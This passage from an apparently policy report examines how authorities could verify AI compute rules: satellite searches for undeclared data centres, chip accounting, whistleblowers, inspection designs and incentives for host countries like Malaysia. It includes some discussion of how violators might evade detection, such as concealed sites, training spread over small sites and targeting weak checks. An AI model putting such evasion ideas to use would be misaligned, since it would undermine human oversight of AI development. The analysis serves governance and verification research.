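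Hiding a data centre lowers the chance of detection, whatever its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 with full confidence. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain, and no public trials have tested it. Hiding can also be inefficient. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective way of evading their meter greatly increased the compute needed for the same result.

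As with customer checks, concealment is a more serious concern when export controls bar the owner from having the chips. A commercial lab would probably announce its own 100 MW data centre in Malaysia, even if it had gone there for lighter safety rules.

### False alarms in a wide search

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a country has 10,000 large buildings, of which ten are undeclared AI data centres. A program examines images of all of them. It flags all ten data centres, and also flags 1% of the other 9,990 buildings by mistake:

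10 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 110 alarms

Only ten of the 110 alarms, or 9%, are correct, so an authority that accused every owner on the list would be wrong in the other 100 cases.

The search would still be very useful, because it would cut the number of buildings that need a closer look from 10,000 to 110. An analyst could dismiss many of those quickly, for instance by spotting loading bays. Sending two inspectors to each of the rest for a week would cost less than $1 million, plus travel, at the earlier estimate of $9,000 a visit. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect images to be most helpful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

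In this example, lowering the false alarm rate would help most. At a rate of 0.1%, the program would raise about 20 alarms, and half would be right. Koopmanschap and Barten report which data centres the classifier found and missed, but not how often it flagged other buildings, so their results don't show how many alarms it would raise in practice.

The example also assumes that the country has no other data centres. If the 10,000 buildings included 100 lawful, declared ones, the program would probably flag those too, and the list would grow to about 210. An authority with a complete register could remove those 100, but at the EU's first-round reporting rate, most of them would stay on the list.

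A search of this kind also needs images of the whole area. Johor covers about 19,000 square kilometres, so one set of high-resolution images would cost almost $300,000 at $15 per square kilometre, and nearly $4 million at $200. Using free images to narrow the search to recently cleared land would save most of this money but miss data centres in existing buildings. Clouds are also a problem in rainy regions such as Malaysia.

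The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding data centres with satellite images. It considers the images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, since even very large ones can look generic, and it describes automatic detection as still mostly an idea. The classifier shows that automatic detection is already possible in a chosen sample of images, but searching a whole country is harder, and nobody has published a test of that.

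### Who uses the chips, and for what

Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes doesn't reveal who uses it. When a lab rents from a cloud company, they often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many customers. If Huawei rented a whole building to one AI developer, the outside of the building would not need to change.

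In the earlier example of a cloud company that rents a 50 MW data centre to one lab, images would show the cooling and a permit might name the company, but neither would identify the lab or show whether it was training a model. Thermal images might confirm that the chips were running, and a fast power meter could suggest that they were training a model, but only the company's records or the lab itself could identify the model.

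Satellite images don't show who trained a model in a data centre or whether anybody tested it, so a safety regulator would still have to ask the owner. An export-control officer could not tell from images of the roof whether the building held Nvidia or Huawei chips, or whether the customer was American or Chinese. Images could help investigators check whether a company has enough buildings for the chips it has bought, although a shortfall of a third would be close to the smallest they could reliably detect.

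## Combining the checks and winning host countries' cooperation

Each check described so far misses something. Satellite images don't show who a building's customers are, billing records identify customers only at declared sites, and a chip register lists only the chips that owners declare. An authority can find much more by combining checks, provided they don't all fail at the same sites. Many checks on sites abroad also need the host country's help.

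### How separate checks add up

Suppose an undeclared data centre has a 50% chance of standing out in satellite images, a 40% chance of standing out in electricity records and a 30% chance of coming to light through chip sales records. These numbers are invented. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that at least one finds the site is

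1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

Three mediocre checks would together find 79% of such sites.

This figure is lower if the checks tend to miss the same sites. Suppose none of the three can find 40% of undeclared sites. If their overall detection rates are still 50%, 40% and 30%, they must find 83%, 67% and 50% of the remaining sites. Together they would find 97% of those, but only 58% of all sites. Satellite images and electricity records can miss the same sites because both are less reliable for small ones. Satellite searches also usually start from announcements, so searches and announcements can both miss the same secretive owner. Sales records don't depend on the size of a building, so adding them to a satellite search should help more than adding aerial photographs.

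Combining checks also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of a country with 10,000 large buildings, three independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary buildings would together flag about 300 of them. If the authority investigated only buildings that at least two checks flagged, it would have about three false alarms, but would find only 35% of the undeclared sites. It usually makes more sense to use a cheap check to choose where to use an expensive one, as when inspectors use satellite images to choose which buildings to visit.

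The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long compared what a state reports with what IAEA inspectors find and with outside information, such as scientific articles and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). To go unnoticed, a false declaration therefore has to fit the other two kinds of evidence. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of open sources on AI, but considers detailed hardware inventories unlikely for now because no international body can demand them.

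Extra checks help only if they cover the route a violator takes. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into four parts: confirming that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A careful violator will exploit whichever part authorities check least well. If authorities would catch a hidden site 79% of the time but undeclared work at a known site only 30% of the time, the violator would use the known site and face a 30% chance of discovery. Better satellite searches for hidden sites would then add almost nothing. Commercial labs are also more likely to misreport work at a known site than to build a secret one.

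### Counting chips instead of buildings

In chip accounting, an authority adds up the AI chips that manufacturers have sold, subtracts those it can trace to an owner, and investigates the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's estimates. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If so, the largest possible hidden cluster would have about a million chips, and only if one owner held all of the missing ones.

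The units are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Based on the H100 figures, a million would draw about 1 GW, a little less than Colossus 2, and could perform 10^26 operations in three days. The cap therefore makes a secret competitor to the largest AI companies unlikely, but a hidden site under the cap could still exceed any current compute threshold.

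Chip accounting is most useful alongside satellite images. A single 1 GW site would be very hard to hide from a satellite. The same chips spread across 200 buildings of 5 MW each might escape notice, but chip accounting limits how many such buildings there can be.

The cap is approximate. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. That was as much as the whole supposed remainder. Two weeks later it added estimates of chips smuggled into China, which its figures for Chinese owners had left out.

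A larger problem is that Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are. A company could openly own 200,000 chips and run 20,000 of them in a building it has not declared. To find the hidden chips, an authority would have to compare each owner's purchases with its declared sites, as investigators did with Megaspeed. A lab avoiding a safety rule would normally have its chips among the 15.7 million.

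*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, would combine sales records from chip and server makers with mandatory reports and satellite images. It also suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends looking for chips both on their way to undeclared sites and after they arrive, so that one search can find chips the other missed.

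New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if authorities tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden sites once, at the start of an agreement.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees may know what satellites can't show, such as who rents a data centre, what the customer is training and whether anybody tested the model.

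*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Moral reasons were a motive in at least 87% of cases and money in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had an effect, so it can't show how often employees see wrongdoing and keep quiet.

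The cases also suggest that tips can come late. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. A training run takes months, so a report may not arrive in time to stop it. An undeclared data centre takes about two years to build, so whistleblowers have more time, and many people work on it who could report it.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers such rewards. At the same rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation under SB 53, which is not much for a researcher who may lose a career at a leading lab. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine of $300 million for the earlier hypothetical developer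 would give a whistleblower $30 million to $90 million. SB 53 does protect some employees from retaliation, but mainly those who manage safety risks, so it probably wouldn't help a technician in Malaysia. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a company can restrict who knows about a project. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will need to know.

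Interviews can uncover information that nobody volunteers, because hiding it requires several people to tell the same false story. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. It also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power, so a right of inspection in an AI agreement might also go unused.

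### Two designs for verifying an agreement

Baker and colleagues combine such checks into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies on a neutral data centre that rival governments build and guard together. Suppose an agreement bans training on certain biological data. As a model trains, its chips or special network devices produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits the developer to the training data without revealing them. The developer later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre. Software there checks the data for banned material and confirms that they match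 the code, so the developer can't substitute other data. Only the result leaves the building, so the rival government never sees the data.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Secure chips, network devices or sensors, possibly one per chip | Existing secure chips or new network devices, and a neutral data centre |
| Access | Confidential declarations of models, data and code; contact with staff | Inspection and continuous monitoring of all hardware involved |
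| Scale | Thousands of chips running for months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Staff as a source | Could verify an agreement without technical checks | A supplement to technical checks |
| Timing | Staff-based checks soon; technical checks after more research | A few years of serious effort |

The designs differ most in how far they trust evidence from people. Baker and colleagues consider staff-based checks the most ready for use, though their reliability is uncertain. Harack and colleagues think these checks are less suited to verifying an agreement on their own. A government that wanted to start next year would do better to follow Baker and colleagues, because interviews could begin while engineers worked on the other checks. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors could start counting chips and installing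 cameras immediately if countries let them in.

Harack and colleagues' timetable looks optimistic because it depends on a level of political effort that no government has yet shown. One version needs network devices that nobody has deployed at scale, and the other uses security features whose current form Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat.

Both designs are meant to work against a state determined to cheat. A regulator checking the safety reports of a lab with customers and investors could manage with much less, such as billing records, electricity figures and occasional visits.

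### When training is spread over small sites

Training methods that spread one run over many small sites weaken any rule that applies only to sites above a certain size. The AI Act and SB 53 count all the compute that goes into a model, so their duties would still apply, but authorities would find it harder to check the total.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or lowering the size threshold at which monitoring begins. Lowering the threshold would be more intrusive because it would cover many universities and small companies. Internet providers could also look for unusual data transfers between sites, though Barnett thinks capable opponents might defeat this. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly.

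Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run a model to answer users' questions but the groups couldn't train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to check the limit but wouldn't need to see the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer that divides its work among more buildings still needs at least as many chips.

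Some AI research needs too little compute for any of these measures to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the innovations used in two leading models.

### What could persuade a host country to help

Other governments can observe data centers in Malaysia by satellite without its permission, but they need that permission to inspect the sites or obtain electricity records. Malaysia gains little from enforcing another country's rules, and a developer that dislikes its questions can build in Indonesia instead. Other governments therefore have to offer Malaysia a benefit for cooperating, or threaten to withhold one.

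Access to chips is the strongest inducement because there are so few suppliers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have used it worldwide. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, 18 close partners of the United States would have had unrestricted access, while China and other embargoed countries faced an effective ban. All other countries would have had conditional access, with caps on the number of chips. Data-centre operators there could have sought special approval if they accepted strict tracking and reporting, and cloud providers would also have had to submit plans to limit Chinese equipment. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows how many host countries would have accepted these terms.

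After withdrawing the rule, the Trump administration turned to individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 has since announced its own framework for securing American AI hardware (cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Companies evidently accept conditions in return for chips, but the full terms are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the reporting works.

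Malaysia tightened its export controls under American pressure. Its trade minister told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. That July, soon after reports that the United States was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits for the export, transhipment and transit of advanced American AI chips. The airport seizure of June 2026 shows that customs officers stop some shipments, but the seized servers were worth less than half a per cent of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. In November 2026 BIS imposed its own licence requirement on Malaysia anyway, and a host country that faces new restrictions after cooperating has less reason to cooperate further.

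These measures all serve export controls. The United States could attach safety conditions to the same licences, for example by requiring a data centre to report large training runs, but no such condition has been made public. Host countries will have less reason to cooperate if Huawei becomes able to supply them with chips in large numbers.

The EU can offer easier access to its market, as it has done with privacy law. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate. Japan added safeguards for European data before gaining this status in 2019, and South Korea strengthened its privacy regulator before gaining it in 2021. The AI Act has no such arrangement for countries that host training. The EU could create one by accepting reports from host authorities that allow joint inspections. This would save developers in those countries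 some paperwork.

Common minimum standards would reduce the business a host could win by being lax. But a country that profits from lax rules has the least reason to sign up, and existing agreements require little of hosts. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, leaves governments wide discretion over private companies and doesn't require data centres to report their computing.

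### Banks, ships and taxes

Governments have faced similar problems with money laundering, unsafe ships and corporate tax.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and sends experts from member governments to assess how countries apply them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan to fix them. Listing carries no automatic sanctions, but foreign banks examine payments from listed countries more closely. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in March 2022 and left in February 2024, after increasing investigations and prosecutions.

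The grey list shows that publicity can push a rich host country to change, at least when banks act on it. It is less clear whether the listed countries stop much criminal money, since assessors can check new laws more easily than their effects. A similar list for AI would need an agreed standard, trusted assessors, and companies with a reason to avoid listed countries. Chip makers, lenders and insurers might take on the banks' role, but they would probably need the threat of penalties, as Chinese banks did before they began refusing Russian payments.

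Port inspections depend less on the lax country's cooperation. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with weak enforcement, but the vessel still has to call at other countries' ports. In 1982, four years after the Amoco Cadiz oil spill off Brittany, 14 European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban repeat offenders. They apply the main international standards even if the country where the ship is registered has not accepted them. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9% in 2000 to about 3% in 2019. Better ships and other rules probably contributed, but owners had a reason to fix defects before reaching Europe.

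The EU's power over AI models sold in Europe is similar, since it doesn't depend on where the data centre is. However, inspectors can see rust on a ship's hull but can tell much less from a finished model about how its developer trained it. Port inspections also miss ships that stay away, such as many of the tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil. The AI equivalent is a model that its developer uses only in-house, outside Europe.

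The global minimum tax gives the host a reason to change its law. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. If a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the missing $10 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment. If the host raises its rate to 15%, the company pays the same total but the host keeps the money. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates introduced top-up taxes that do this in January 2025.

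For AI, a home country could inspect its developers' foreign sites unless the host carried out an equivalent inspection. The host then couldn't attract developers by being lax, but it would have less reason to cooperate than under the tax agreement, because it would have to pay for inspections instead of collecting tax. Its main gain would be keeping foreign officials out. An AI standard would also depend heavily on the United States. In January 2026 the countries in the tax agreement agreed to exempt American groups from most top-up taxes, except those a host charges on profits made in its own territory. A similar exemption from an AI standard would leave out most of the leading developers.

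### Objections from host countries

Some governments would object that inspections help enforce another jurisdiction's law. Malaysia might reasonably ask why its officials should check whether a Californian lab had filed a report required by California law. Hosts may also worry that inspectors would collect military or commercial secrets. Barnett warns that even governments that are following the rules may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Harack and colleagues advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that governments have less reason to keep inspectors out.

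Unequal access to chips is the other main grievance. The Diffusion Rule's favoured group included only ten of the 27 EU members, and two European Commissioners publicly objected. The rule would also have required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A country outside the favoured group could fairly conclude that the system protected American dominance as well as security. The Chip Security Act would likewise subject foreign data centres, but not American ones, to checks.

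Countries without nuclear weapons accept nuclear inspections in return for a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise promise chips or computing time to host countries that admit inspectors. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such transfers today, but only if the supplier could tolerate the risk of misuse. Reciprocal inspections would answer the complaint about double standards, though the United States has shown little sign of wanting foreign inspectors at its own data centres, such as those in Memphis and Abilene.

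A host can also cooperate under its own law, as Singapore did when it investigated possible false declarations in the Megaspeed case. For AI safety rules, a host could make it an offence to lie to a data centre about a large training run. Its own officials would carry out the inspections, and it could decide which findings to share with the developer's home country.
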